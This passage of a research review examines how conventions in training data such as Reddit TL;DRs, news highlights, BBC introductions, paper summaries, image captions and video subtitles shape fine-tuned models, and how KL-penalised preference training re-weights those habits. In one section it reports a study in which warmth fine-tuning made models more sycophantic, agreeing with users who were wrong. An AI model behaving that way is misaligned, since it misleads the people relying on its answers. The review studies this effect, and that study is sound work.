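When a prompt exceeds 512 tokens, the program drops the post's last paragraph, which in the r/tifu example describes how the evening ended. If the poster's TL;DR mentions the missing ending, the model learns to add plausible details that aren't in its input. Truncation should affect few posts, because Stiennon and colleagues had already removed those with bodies longer than 512 tokens. The same problem arises whenever a TL;DR relies on a picture or an earlier post.

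Some conventions also appear when the label is the only part of the prompt that comes from Reddit. Stiennon and colleagues gave their models news articles followed by "TL;DR:", with no subreddit named. The supervised 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit wrote summaries averaging 127 characters, while a model of the same size trained on news summaries averaged 300. The short length came partly from the researchers' length filter, but the model learned it from the demonstrations as it would any other pattern.

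### The ceiling in the TL;DR case

Labellers scored the overall quality of summaries from 1 to 7, where 7 meant an excellent representation of the post. They gave a 7 to 20 per cent of the summaries from the supervised 6.7-billion-parameter model and to 23 per cent of the posters' own TL;DRs. The fine-tuned model's summaries were about as good as the TL;DRs it was trained to imitate, and the share of 7s rose well above both figures only after the preference stage.

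Direct comparisons gave similar results. Labellers preferred summaries from a supervised model with about 13 billion parameters to the posters' own TL;DRs 43 per cent of the time. A model that imitated the posters perfectly would be expected to win half of these comparisons under ordinary sampling.

The limit that Zhang and colleagues proved applies to ordinary sampling, so at temperature zero the supervised models could in principle have beaten the posters, as two of the chess models beat their players, but they didn't. The TL;DRs' main weaknesses, such as missing context, may be common to most posters, in which case low temperature wouldn't remove them. Or low temperature may have removed some of the posters' lapses, but the models made enough mistakes of their own to cancel the gain. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right, because they combine conventions, careless writing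 and factual errors.

It is also unclear how much better a supervised model would have done with different demonstrations. A fair test would have required labellers to spend as much time writing good summaries as they spent comparing them, which Stiennon and colleagues considered too expensive. The performance limit they found applies to supervised models trained on these TL;DRs, and better demonstrations might raise it without any change to the training method.

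### The superficial alignment hypothesis

A base model has already been trained on many kinds of writing, probably including TL;DRs. Fine-tuning might therefore teach it little new and mainly make one familiar way of writing more likely than the others. Zhou and colleagues' version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users.

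"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes a 65-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples, chosen and written in a consistent assistant's style. People tended to prefer its answers to those of a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. If so few examples are enough, the model must have had most of the relevant ability before fine-tuning.

If the hypothesis is right about TL;DRs, a model that writes as "I" and leaves out the background can still write a full summary for an outsider, and a little training or a clear instruction might get it to do so. The hypothesis also implies that a model picks up conventions quickly, so a developer can't avoid them by stopping training early.

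Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested that hypothesis by fine-tuning models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding and other tasks. In the models' wrong answers to mathematics and multi-step reasoning questions, errors of style and format levelled off after about 100 examples, while errors of reasoning kept falling as more were added. Overall accuracy rose roughly as a power of the number of examples.

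They also compared a model fine-tuned on the 1,000 LIMA examples with one fine-tuned on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7 per cent of the test problems and the mathematics model solved 46.5 per cent. GPT-4o, as judge, nevertheless chose the LIMA model's answers 84.4 per cent of the time and the mathematics model's 0.24 per cent of the time. The LIMA model had easily picked up an assistant's style, and the judge favoured that style over correct answers.

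The smallest subreddit in the TL;DR training set, r/Cooking, supplied 114 posts. That would be about enough to teach a model the subreddit's habits if they were as easy to learn as the format of a mathematics answer. They are probably harder to learn, because the mathematics answers all followed one strict pattern and posters don't follow one.

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) later defined superficial knowledge differently, as whatever a model could gain by adjusting only its last layer, which turns its internal state into probabilities for the next token. Adjusting that layer was enough to match fully trained models on safety and on avoiding toxic language, but not on mathematics or truthfulness.

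Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute arose because nobody had defined the terms. They measure how much information someone must add to a model to reach a given level of performance:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $P$ is a program that can use the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\delta$ is the score the program must reach on task $T$. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model, and its length is measured in bits. No procedure is certain to find the shortest program, so the lengths found are upper limits on the minimum.

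The amounts were often tiny. The base models solved less than 30 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2 per cent, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4 per cent. Much longer programs added little. Reaching a base model's best performance could take far more, up to several gigabytes in one case, while already post-trained models needed very little. This partly reconciles the earlier results, since a small addition can achieve a lot even when the last improvements require a much larger one.

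None of these studies measured a community's conventions, so they are only indirect evidence about TL;DRs. Writing in the first person and ending with a question are similar to the formats that models learned from a few examples. "End by asking for advice" is only a few bytes long, and a capable model would probably need little more information than that to follow it.

The habit of leaving out context may be harder to correct than the habit of writing in the first person. A summarizer has to judge which details matter, and a model fine-tuned on TL;DRs practises that judgement on examples by people who assumed their readers had the post. If fine-tuning improves the skill itself, as it did with mathematical reasoning, the model may learn to select details for readers who have the post instead of readers who see only the summary. Telling it to write in the third person would then change the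 pronouns without adding the missing context.

### Experiments that separate style from content

Researchers can test whether a style affects more than wording by changing the style of the training data and keeping the content the same. Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*. They rewrote a model's answers to sound warmer, then fine-tuned five models on them. The models' warmth rose most in the first two passes through the data. The models also became less accurate and more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users who were wrong. This suggests that training a model on a style can also change its other behaviour.

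*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) argues that the experiment lacks an important control. Fine-tuning on any new set of conversations can make a model less accurate, whatever their tone. To isolate the effect of warmth, researchers also need to fine-tune a model on the same conversations without the warm rewriting. The 2026 study adds this control and rejects the idea that empathy itself is to blame.

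A comparable experiment with TL;DRs would pair each post with two summaries containing the same facts, one following Reddit's conventions and one written plainly. A separate model would be trained on each style. If the model trained on Reddit-style summaries left out more context than the other when summarizing new posts, the convention would have affected its choice of content as well as its wording. No published study seems to have done this.

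## The same effect with news highlights, paper summaries, forum answers, captions and subtitles

People also write news highlights, paper summaries, forum answers, picture captions and subtitles for readers who have something else in front of them, such as a headline, a picture or a video. Developers have used all of these texts to train or test models. The writers' conventions make sense where the text first appeared, but cause problems when a model has to work without that context.

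### News highlights

CNN and the Daily Mail put short bullet points, called highlights, beside many of their online articles. The widely used CNN/Daily Mail dataset uses these highlights as summaries. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to rate, on a scale of 1 to 7, both the highlights and the first three sentences of the article. The first three sentences averaged 6.23 and the highlights 5.54.

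Length accounts for much of the gap, because the three-sentence openings were about 50 per cent longer than the highlights and covered more. The openings scored about 0.34 points higher for each extra 100 characters. At that rate, shortening them from an average of 475 characters to the highlights' 314 would lower their score to about 5.68, still slightly above the highlights' score.

The researchers then checked whether the labellers had made a mistake. In 20 of 143 comparisons, labellers rated the three sentences at least 3 points higher than the highlights. They preferred the highlights by a similar margin in only 7. Of the 20 poorly rated highlights, 13 omitted a key point of the article and 10 added information that was not in it. Highlights are often written for readers who have seen the headline, which the dataset does not include. Stiennon and colleagues concluded that the labellers'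 judgements were reasonable.

Leaving out these 20 cases would have improved the highlights' relative score by about half a point, so the minority of highlights that failed badly caused most of the difference. The check doesn't show how common milder versions of the same faults are. The bullet-point form probably mattered less, because the labelling instructions for news put less weight on how smoothly the sentences read.

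Models trained on the highlights did not copy them closely. The table compares two such models with the highlights and the articles' opening sentences. Copying is again measured as the share of matching two-word sequences.

| Summary | Average length in characters | Quality (1–7) | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 314 | 5.54 | 36.8% |
| First three sentences | 475 | 6.23 | All, by definition |
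| Supervised 6.7-billion-parameter model | 300 | 5.40 | 66.0% (1.3-billion-parameter version) |
| T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters | 316 | 5.92 | 68.8% |

T5's output scored higher than the highlights it was trained on, was almost the same length, and copied nearly twice as much from the article. A model can't predict which outside fact a journalist will add, but it can always reuse the article's words. Choosing likely text may therefore have removed some of the additions, much as a low temperature removes rare jokes. The scores don't show whether T5 also left out points in the headline.

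Nobody fixed the dataset in this case. Stiennon and colleagues trained on TL;DRs instead, mainly because simple methods did so well on news, and they warned against treating highlights as reference summaries. Adding the headlines to the input would give a model the context for what the highlights omit, but the model would still learn to omit it.

### BBC introductions

Articles on the BBC's website open with a one-sentence introduction, usually written by the same journalist as the rest. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built the XSum dataset from 226,711 of these articles. They removed each introduction and used it as the summary of the remaining text.

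Their example is a report about a light aircraft that made an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal and killed a man and a child. Without its introduction, the article begins with the location of "the incident", and a reader has to work out what the incident was from later sentences that mention the plane and its emergency landing. The journalist didn't need to explain it there because anyone who reached that sentence had just read the introduction.

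In XSum, 36 per cent of the words in the summaries do not appear in the articles, compared with 17 per cent for both CNN and the Daily Mail. Narayan and colleagues wanted a dataset on which copying would fail, and they took the new words as a sign of paraphrase and synthesis. But some of those words add facts that the rest of the article doesn't contain.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) includes a news introduction that dates a London mayoral election to 2016, a year the rest of the article doesn't mention. One model trained on XSum also gave the correct year, but it changed the candidate's name from Zac Goldsmith to "Zac Goldwin". Another model called him "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith", although he was a Conservative. These models had learned that introductions contain names and background, and they filled in both with guesses.

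Annotators then checked one-sentence summaries of 500 articles, including the journalists' introductions and the output of four models. More than 70 per cent of the summaries contained something that the article did not support. Most of the unsupported material came from outside the article, and over 90 per cent of that outside material was wrong. The journalists knew the story, so their additions were often true.

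These figures describe models from 2020 and earlier, so they are weak evidence of how often current models make such errors. Even among those older models, the pretrained ones did better, and more of their additions were true. Researchers now use the annotated summaries mainly to test error detection. *Thomson* (2026), for example, includes a test where a model must decide whether the article supports the summary, using 1,250 of these summaries.

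Maynez and colleagues did not want to ban additions, since true background can improve a summary, but they noted that researchers disagreed about this. They suggested checking whether the summary follows logically from the article, a test that matched human judgements of faithfulness better than word overlap did. A model that knows more can follow the BBC's convention with fewer errors, but that convention would still be wrong for a developer who wants every statement in a summary to come from the article.

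### One-sentence summaries of scientific papers

Computer scientists submit papers to OpenReview, a website that also publishes the peer reviews, and many add a one-sentence TL;DR for reviewers and other researchers. Cachola, Lo and colleagues built the SciTLDR dataset from these sentences in *TLDR* (2020). They write that what such a summary should include "follows (community-specific) commonsense", and they assume its readers already know terms such as "LSTM", a type of neural network.

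The researchers also wanted summaries from a reviewer's point of view for the papers they set aside for development and testing. Peer reviews often begin by summarizing the paper, so they gave computer science students the first 128 words of a review and asked them to turn the summary into a single sentence, keeping the reviewer's wording where possible. Two researchers then recorded the kinds of information in each type of summary for 76 papers.

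| Information in the summary | Authors' summaries | Summaries based on reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Field or topic | 85.6% | 90.8% |
| Problem or motivation | 29.0% | 32.9% |
| Type of contribution, such as a method or dataset | 68.4% | 76.3% |
| Details or description | 43.4% | 57.9% |
| Results or findings | 29.0% | 17.1% |
| Value, such as "novel" or "state-of-the-art" | 23.7% | 7.9% |

Authors were more likely to mention results and three times as likely to say why the work was valuable. The comparison covered only 76 papers, and the differences were nine summaries for results and twelve for value, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

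The students' instructions may explain part of the difference. The students had to leave out the reviewer's opinions, which can include calling a method novel, although the instructions also listed novelty as something a summary might include. They also saw only the start of each review, which may not have covered the results. But the students were also told to leave out excessive detail about methods, and their summaries still contained more detail than the authors' did, a difference that probably comes from the reviewers.

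Both groups described the same papers in about 20 words, so this comparison is cleaner than any between subreddits. But it compares two roles more than two communities. An author wants people to read and accept the paper, while a reviewer opens by showing that they have understood it. About 85 per cent of the papers in SciTLDR come from one machine-learning conference, ICLR, and researchers in that field often act as both author and reviewer, so the same person could follow either convention depending on their role at the time.

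The training set contains only authors' summaries. In the author's summary of a paper about infinitely wide neural networks, the researchers "demonstrate its competitive performance", while the summary based on a review mentions "experimental results on small datasets". Two trained models' summaries of the same paper began "We propose a principled approach" and "We study the initialisation requirements". Both models wrote as if they were the authors, just as models trained on TL;DRs write as the poster, and neither mentioned the small datasets. This is only one example, but a reader choosing papers with such a tool would apparently get the authors' own account.

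Cachola and colleagues did not treat this as a fault or try to correct it. Their automatic scoring compared each output with all the human summaries of a paper and kept the best match, so a model could score well by imitating only the authors' summaries. Training one model on authors' summaries and another on summaries based on reviews would show how much of the difference in emphasis carries over to the models' output. SciTLDR has no review-based summaries in its training set, so that experiment would need new data.

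### Answers from "Explain Like I'm Five"

On the subreddit r/explainlikeimfive, people ask for simple explanations of complicated things. The ELI5 dataset collects these questions and uses the highest-voted replies as reference answers. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used the same questions to train a model that searches the web, but they wanted a different kind of answer.

People on the forum want original, simplified explanations that they couldn't already find online. Nakano and colleagues wanted relevant, coherent answers supported by trustworthy sources. Reddit answers don't usually cite sources, and many questions get only a few low-effort replies.

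The researchers therefore kept the community's questions and replaced its answers. Demonstrators searched the web in a text-based browser, saved useful passages and wrote an answer citing them. The researchers collected about 6,000 demonstrations, 92 per cent of them for ELI5 questions, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. In the best version, the model produced 64 answers to each question and a reward model chose one.

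Labellers preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69 per cent of the time, and to the demonstrators' own answers 56 per cent of the time. An earlier system by Krishna and colleagues had beaten the Reddit answers in only 23 per cent of comparisons. Better demonstrations can't explain all of the improvement, because the earlier system used much less computing power and WebGPT also had a search engine and a reward model. Selection alone made a large difference, as labellers preferred answers chosen from 64 candidates to unselected answers from the same fine-tuned model 68 per cent of the time. Nakano and colleagues did not train the same model on Reddit answers, which would have isolated the effect of replacing them with demonstrations.

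The comparison with Reddit also has a problem. The researchers removed WebGPT's references and hired new labellers, giving them only brief instructions, but the two kinds of answer still differed in style. A short, simple explanation might lose to a fuller one even if it was exactly what the person on the forum had asked for. The researchers also told labellers not to follow links in the Reddit answers, which could have made those answers look worse. Nakano and colleagues considered the comparison with their demonstrators more meaningful, because WebGPT and the demonstrators were trying to do the same thing.

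WebGPT's answers resemble the demonstrators' in style. When asked why people decided that certain words were "bad", the model began "We have all been taught" and then gave general categories of bad words with numbered references. This is closer to a school essay than to an explanation for a five-year-old. Commissioning new answers let the researchers control the purpose and effort behind the demonstrations, but it also replaced the forum's conventions with those of people hired to follow instructions.

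### Image captions

Image generators learn from pictures paired with text. Much of the text is alt-text, which website owners attach to a picture mainly for people who can't see it. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues), OpenAI's report on its image generator DALL·E 3, argues that such text describes the picture poorly.

They write that people tend to name the main subject and leave out the background, such as the sink in a kitchen or a stop sign beside the road. Captions also tend to omit the number, position, size and colour of objects. A sighted reader can see all of this. Other alt-text has a different purpose. In the report's examples, a picture of a bathtub has the text "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk", and a picture of a quilt has "is he finished...just about!", which presumably made sense on the page where it appeared.

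Betker and colleagues suspected that these captions caused image generators to ignore parts of users' requests. If captions rarely mention where things are, a generator has few chances to learn how words such as "behind" should affect a picture. The researchers also trained a captioner, a model that writes descriptions of images, on the same kind of data. It described images well but tended to leave out details, as the web captions had.

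To correct this, they fine-tuned the captioner on a small set of long descriptions that covered the background, colours, style and any visible writing. They then used it to write a new caption for every image in the training set. They also made a version with short captions that described only the main subject.

For the test, the researchers trained three identical image models on the same pictures. One learned only from the original captions. The other two learned from mixtures in which 95 per cent of the captions were synthetic, short for one model and long for the other. The researchers then used CLIP, a model that compares pictures and text, to measure how well the images matched the prompts. Both models trained on synthetic captions did slightly better than the first when the prompts were original captions, and much better when the prompts were detailed synthetic ones. The small improvement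 is more convincing, because the detailed prompts came from the same captioner as the training data. In a further test, models trained on a larger share of synthetic captions did better.

This experiment changed only the captions, so it is better evidence for replacing a community's text than the comparison between WebGPT and Reddit. It doesn't separate the effect of the convention of leaving out background from the effects of errors and advertisements, because the new captions replaced all three.

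The captioner also introduced its own stylistic patterns. Betker and colleagues worried that it might end every caption with a full stop or begin each one with "a", and they kept 5 per cent of the original captions partly to limit such effects. In the report's example, the new caption for the bathtub reads like a property listing, describing the bathroom as "luxurious" with a "serene and relaxing ambiance".

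Training had adapted DALL·E 3 to long descriptions, which most people don't write, so the researchers had GPT-4 expand users' requests first. On one set of test prompts, a version of GPT-4 that can see images judged 70.4 per cent of DALL·E 3's pictures correct with the original prompts and 81.0 per cent with expanded ones. The captioner's mistakes also carried over to DALL·E 3. The captioner was unreliable about the position of objects and invented species names for plants and birds, and DALL·E 3 had trouble with positions and species.

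### Transcripts and subtitles

OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, was trained on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet. Many of these transcripts name the speaker. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that early versions of Whisper also added speakers' names, which were plausible but almost always wrong. The model processes 30 seconds of audio at a time, which is rarely enough to identify the speaker. Like the models trained on BBC introductions, it had learned to supply information that only the original writers had.

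The researchers removed this behaviour by briefly fine-tuning Whisper on the transcripts that contained no speaker names. Nobody had to write new transcripts, because the existing data included enough without names. The paper gives no figures for how often names appeared before or after the fine-tuning.

They had also tried to keep out a style they called "transcript-ese", which comes from other speech recognisers. Their filters checked for signs of machine transcription, such as text entirely in capitals or without any commas, and so would not be expected to catch what human subtitlers add to a video.

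One such habit is thanking the audience. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) gave Whisper 301,317 recordings without speech, including noises, animal sounds and silence. It produced words for 40.3 per cent of them. "Thanks for watching" made up 10.32 per cent of these transcripts, and "subtitles by the amara org community" made up 0.46 per cent, or more than 500 cases. Others included "hello everyone welcome to my channel" and a credit to a named transcriber.

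Barański and colleagues attribute these phrases to training on video transcripts. The credits are the clearest evidence, because hardly anyone says them aloud. Amara, for example, is a platform where volunteers subtitle videos, and its credit appears as on-screen text. If such lines often appear over closing music or silence, Whisper would learn to write them when nobody is speaking. The researchers did not trace them to particular training files, however. The most common output, "thank you", made up 24.76 per cent of the invented transcripts, but it is weaker evidence because people say it in every kind of recording.

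Whisper invents phrases like these in other languages too. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, combined existing lists of invented phrases into a collection of 40,891 in 100 languages, including the Russian for "to be continued" and the Malay for "thank you for watching". Zolkepli also tested Whisper on 4,421 real recordings without speech, and 53.6 per cent of the outputs from its large-v3 version exactly matched a phrase in the collection. Most of these recordings were included because large-v3 had already failed on them, so the result shows what it tends to write, not how often it fails.

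Developers can deal with the phrases without retraining the model. Barański and colleagues tested several methods on speech with noise added before or after it. Whisper's word error rate was 104.8 per cent (it can exceed 100 because invented words count as errors). Deleting known phrases and repeated text reduced it to 17.1 per cent. Cutting out sections without speech before transcription, using a separate program, reduced it to 8.0 per cent, and combining the two methods reduced it to 6.5 per cent. The list of phrases to delete has to leave out "thank you", because deleting it would also remove it where somebody actually said it.

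The same difficulty makes retraining harder than it was for speakers' names. Transcripts without names still contain all the speech, but video presenters do say "thanks for watching", and a recogniser should write it down when they do. Zolkepli examined a Malay version of Whisper whose training included many clips without speech. The Malay version wrote words for 16.7 per cent of silent clips, compared with 61.9 per cent for large-v3. But when synthetic voices spoke the stock phrases, it recovered 41.1 per cent of them, compared with 69.8 per cent for large-v3. This comparison is rough, because the Malay version had also become much less accurate in most other languages.

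Zolkepli then ran a better-controlled experiment with 33 pairs of fine-tuned models. Both models in a pair learned from clips without speech and some ordinary speech, and one also learned from 22,845 recordings of synthetic voices saying the stock phrases. Adding these recordings reduced invented words on real audio without speech in 31 pairs and improved recognition of the spoken phrases in 32. In the best model, the share of silent clips transcribed as words fell from 61.9 to 2.4 per cent, and the share of spoken phrases it recovered rose to 82.7 per cent.

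That model still wrote words for 47.8 per cent of the 4,421 difficult recordings. Its word error rate on a standard English test rose from 3.5 to 4.1 per cent, and its average error across 58 languages rose by nearly a third. The added recordings also reduced the share of training clips with an empty transcript from 77 to 47 per cent. Zolkepli regards this change as part of how the method works, but it means that recordings of other speech might have helped too.

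Whisper's errors could also spread to newer speech recognisers, because developers train some of them on Whisper's transcripts. Developers usually filter out the invented phrases first, but Zolkepli argues that this removes the evidence of the problem without correcting it, because the training data then contains almost no examples in which the right transcript is empty. The study did not test these newer models, so it is unclear how much they repeat Whisper's stock phrases.

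## How the preference stage re-weights the conventions

Supervised fine-tuning leaves a model with a mixture of habits, in roughly the proportions found in the community's writing. The preference stage changes those proportions by making each kind of output more or less likely according to which outputs labellers chose. But it starts from the supervised model's probabilities, so the community's writing still affects the result.

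### Turning comparisons into scores

Stiennon and colleagues gave labellers pairs of summaries of the same post. The summaries came from supervised models, models that had already gone through a preference stage with earlier comparisons, and the posters themselves. About 44 per cent of the pairs included the poster's own TL;DR.

Before comparing two summaries, labellers read them without the post and wrote down what they understood. The researchers used these notes, which they called "naive interpretations", to reveal ambiguities that a reader who knew the post might miss. A TL;DR that makes sense only beside its post should do badly at this step. Labellers then rated, on a nine-point scale, their confidence that one summary was better than the other.

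A labeller's choice between two summaries gives evidence only about the ways they differ. If both use "I", the choice doesn't show whether the labeller would have preferred "he" or "she". Nearly all the candidate summaries came from posters or from models that had learned from them, so labellers probably saw few in the third person. They would have seen many more pairs in which only one summary gave enough background.

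The reward model began as a copy of a supervised model with a new output layer, which produces a single number for a post and a summary. Its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

where $y_w$ is the summary the labeller chose for post $x$, $y_l$ is the one the labeller rejected, and $r$ is the score. The function $\sigma$ converts a gap between two scores into the probability that the higher-scoring summary wins. A gap of zero means an even chance, a gap of 0.5 means 62 per cent and a gap of 2 means 88 per cent. Only gaps affect the loss, so the researchers were free to choose the zero point, and they set the average score of the posters' TL;DRs to zero.

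A gap of 0.5 is realistic. Stiennon and colleagues removed some TL;DRs from the supervised training set because of their length, swearing or other faults, and the reward model later scored the removed ones more than 0.5 lower, on average, than the ones they kept.

### The reward and its penalty

The next step, in which the summarizing model learns from the scores of its own summaries, is called reinforcement learning. It needs posts but no TL;DRs, so the researchers could use about 273,000 posts, more than twice as many as in supervised fine-tuning. The model wrote a million summaries in all. The reward for each was

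$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_0$ is the supervised model, $p$ is the model in training and $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. If the new model is twice as likely as the supervised model to write a certain summary, that summary loses $0.69\beta$ of its reward.

Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the model from writing the same kind of summary every time and to keep the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on. OpenAI researchers had already used such a penalty in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where labellers chose the best of four outputs rather than the better of two.

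According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model receives a score only when the summary is complete, but the penalty accumulates with each token. A slight change in wording at every token can therefore add up to as large a penalty as one big change.

### The best possible result

For a single post, the model's average reward is

$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y p(y \mid x) \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

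To find the model that maximises it, multiply each supervised probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescale the results to sum to one:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y p_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Taking logarithms gives $r = \beta \log (p^*/p_0) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the average reward leaves

$$J(p) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$$

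Training can't change the first term, because $Z$ depends only on the supervised model and the scores. The divergence is smallest when $p$ equals $p^*$, so $p^*$ is the optimum.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, study this optimum by comparing two outputs at a time. For two summaries of the same post,

$$\frac{p^*(y_1 \mid x)}{p^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{p_0(y_1 \mid x)}{p_0(y_2 \mid x)} \times \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

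If two responses score equally, the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the supervised model, whatever the value of $\beta$. At the optimum, conventions that labellers dislike therefore become less common, those they like become more common, and those that don't affect the score stay as common as they were.

### The jokes again

Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that the supervised model jokes in 25 per cent of its TL;DRs and summarizes in the rest, which is one joke for every three summaries. Suppose also that every joke scores 0.5 less than every summary, so that summaries win 62 per cent of comparisons with jokes. With $\beta$ at 0.35, the optimum multiplies the ratio of jokes to summaries by $\exp(-0.5/0.35)$, or 0.24, and jokes fall to about 7 per cent of TL;DRs. With $\beta$ at 0.05, it multiplies the ratio by $\exp(-10)$, and about one TL;DR in 66,000 is a joke.

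| Labellers' choices | Jokes at $\beta$ = 0.35 | Jokes at $\beta$ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries win 62% of comparisons | 7% | 0.0015% |
| Each wins half | 25% | 25% |
| Jokes win 62% of comparisons | 58% | 99.99% |

Stiennon and colleagues used both settings, 0.35 for an early model and 0.05 for their main ones. At 0.05, even a tiny preference has a large effect. If summaries won only 51 per cent of comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of 0.04, jokes would fall from 25 to 13 per cent.

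Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show how this affects disagreement. When 80 per cent of people prefer one of two outputs that were equally likely before preference training, the optimal model produces it 99.9999 per cent of the time if $\beta$, the weight on the KL penalty, is 0.1. They report that developers usually choose values between 0.01 and 0.1. They attribute this loss of diversity to the KL penalty, but removing the penalty would make it worse. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains that without a penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the single highest-scoring text. With a penalty, every output keeps some probability, though the less popular output in this example keeps only about 0.0001 per cent.

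Slocum and colleagues want models to represent minority opinions, so they regard this sharpening as a fault. A developer who wants to remove jokes would welcome it if labellers dislike the jokes and don't also slightly dislike something worth keeping.

Lowering the temperature also makes rare jokes disappear, but it always favours the majority habit, whereas the preference stage can make a minority habit the most common one. Suppose that one TL;DR in a thousand is in the third person and that labellers prefer these by a reward margin of 0.5. By GX-Chen and colleagues' formula, the two styles become equally common when $\beta$ is about 0.07. The third person stays below 1 per cent when $\beta$ is 0.35 and rises to 96 per cent when it is 0.05.

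The result also depends on the post. In a storytelling forum where 85 per cent of TL;DRs are jokes, the same dislike of jokes would reduce that share to 58 per cent at a $\beta$ of 0.35. If the first token determines whether the model jokes, a program that ran the model at temperature zero would still produce only jokes there.

The share of jokes can change even when labellers choose jokes and summaries equally often, because some jokes are better than others. Suppose that all summaries of a post score zero, half of the jokes score 0.5 and the other half score −0.5. Labellers would choose jokes over summaries exactly half the time. But the optimum increases the good jokes by much more than it reduces the bad ones, so jokes would rise from 25 to 42 per cent at a $\beta$ of 0.35 and to 99.97 per cent at 0.05. Their share stays the same only if jokes and summaries have the same spread of scores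 as well as the same average.

### How real training differs from the optimum

Training adjusts a network a little at a time, using a limited number of sampled summaries, and stops short of the optimum. Stiennon and colleagues' comparison of reinforcement learning with best-of-N shows this. Best-of-N, the method WebGPT used, keeps the highest-scoring of N outputs from the supervised model. For the same average score, the reinforcement learning models had moved further from the supervised model than best-of-N had. The optimum involves the least movement possible for its score, so these models can't have reached it, and some of the changes from training earned no reward.

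The KL divergence between the final 6.7-billion-parameter model and its supervised version was 14.0, measured in natural logarithms. A typical summary from the final model was therefore about 1.2 million times as likely as it had been under the supervised version, though the divergence was only about 0.3 per token over 48 tokens. Removing every joke in the invented example would take a divergence of only 0.29 for the whole summary, so the preference stage must have changed a great deal besides the balance between a few types of TL;DR.

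Reinforcement learning can also narrow a model's output even when the scores don't favour less variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that settle on a few outputs even though others earn nearly the same reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers an explanation for the case where $\beta$ is small. A real network may be unable to represent the optimum, and training then favours whatever raises the reward, even if the result is much less varied than the optimum. A convention that labellers don't care about could therefore disappear or become dominant by accident.

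### What labellers were asked to reward

Stiennon and colleagues told labellers that a good summary is a shorter text that conveys the same information as the post and tries to accomplish the same purpose. They listed six qualities and asked labellers to give more weight to those near the top. The last column of the table below gives each quality's probable effect on a TL;DR's conventions.

| Quality, most important first | What labellers considered | Probable effect |
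|---|---|---|
| Essence | Whether the summary represents the post well | Fewer jokes, more context |
| Clarity | Whether it is easy to read and expresses ideas clearly | Less insider shorthand |
| Accuracy | Whether it has the same information as the post | Less exaggeration |
| Purpose | Whether it serves the same purpose as the post | More requests for advice, when the post makes one |
| Concision | Whether it is short and to the point | Less padding |
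| Style | Whether it matches the style of the post | More first-person writing |

The researchers didn't ask for a neutral report by an outsider. A summary that began "A 20-year-old man asks" would lose some credit for style, and one that left out the poster's request would lose credit for purpose. The criteria therefore gave some weight to keeping the poster's voice, even though style came last. If labellers rarely saw a summary in the third person, they also had few chances to prefer one.

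The purpose criterion could also have kept labelers from marking down jokes. A post on r/tifu is partly meant to entertain, so a punchline may serve that purpose without conveying the post's essence. Essence had more weight, but the researchers gave no fixed rule for trading one quality against another. Labelers probably objected less to insider vocabulary than ordinary outsiders would, because their instructions included a table translating Reddit terms into common language.

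One difficult comparison shows how these qualities can conflict. A woman on r/weddingplanning is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress because her mother left when she was 14. She fears that she will cry and offend her future mother-in-law, who is coming to help, and she is also having trouble with her bridal party. Neither of the two summaries mentions her own mother. One mentions doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party, while the other says only that she will "turn into a blubbering baby and offend my mother-in-law".

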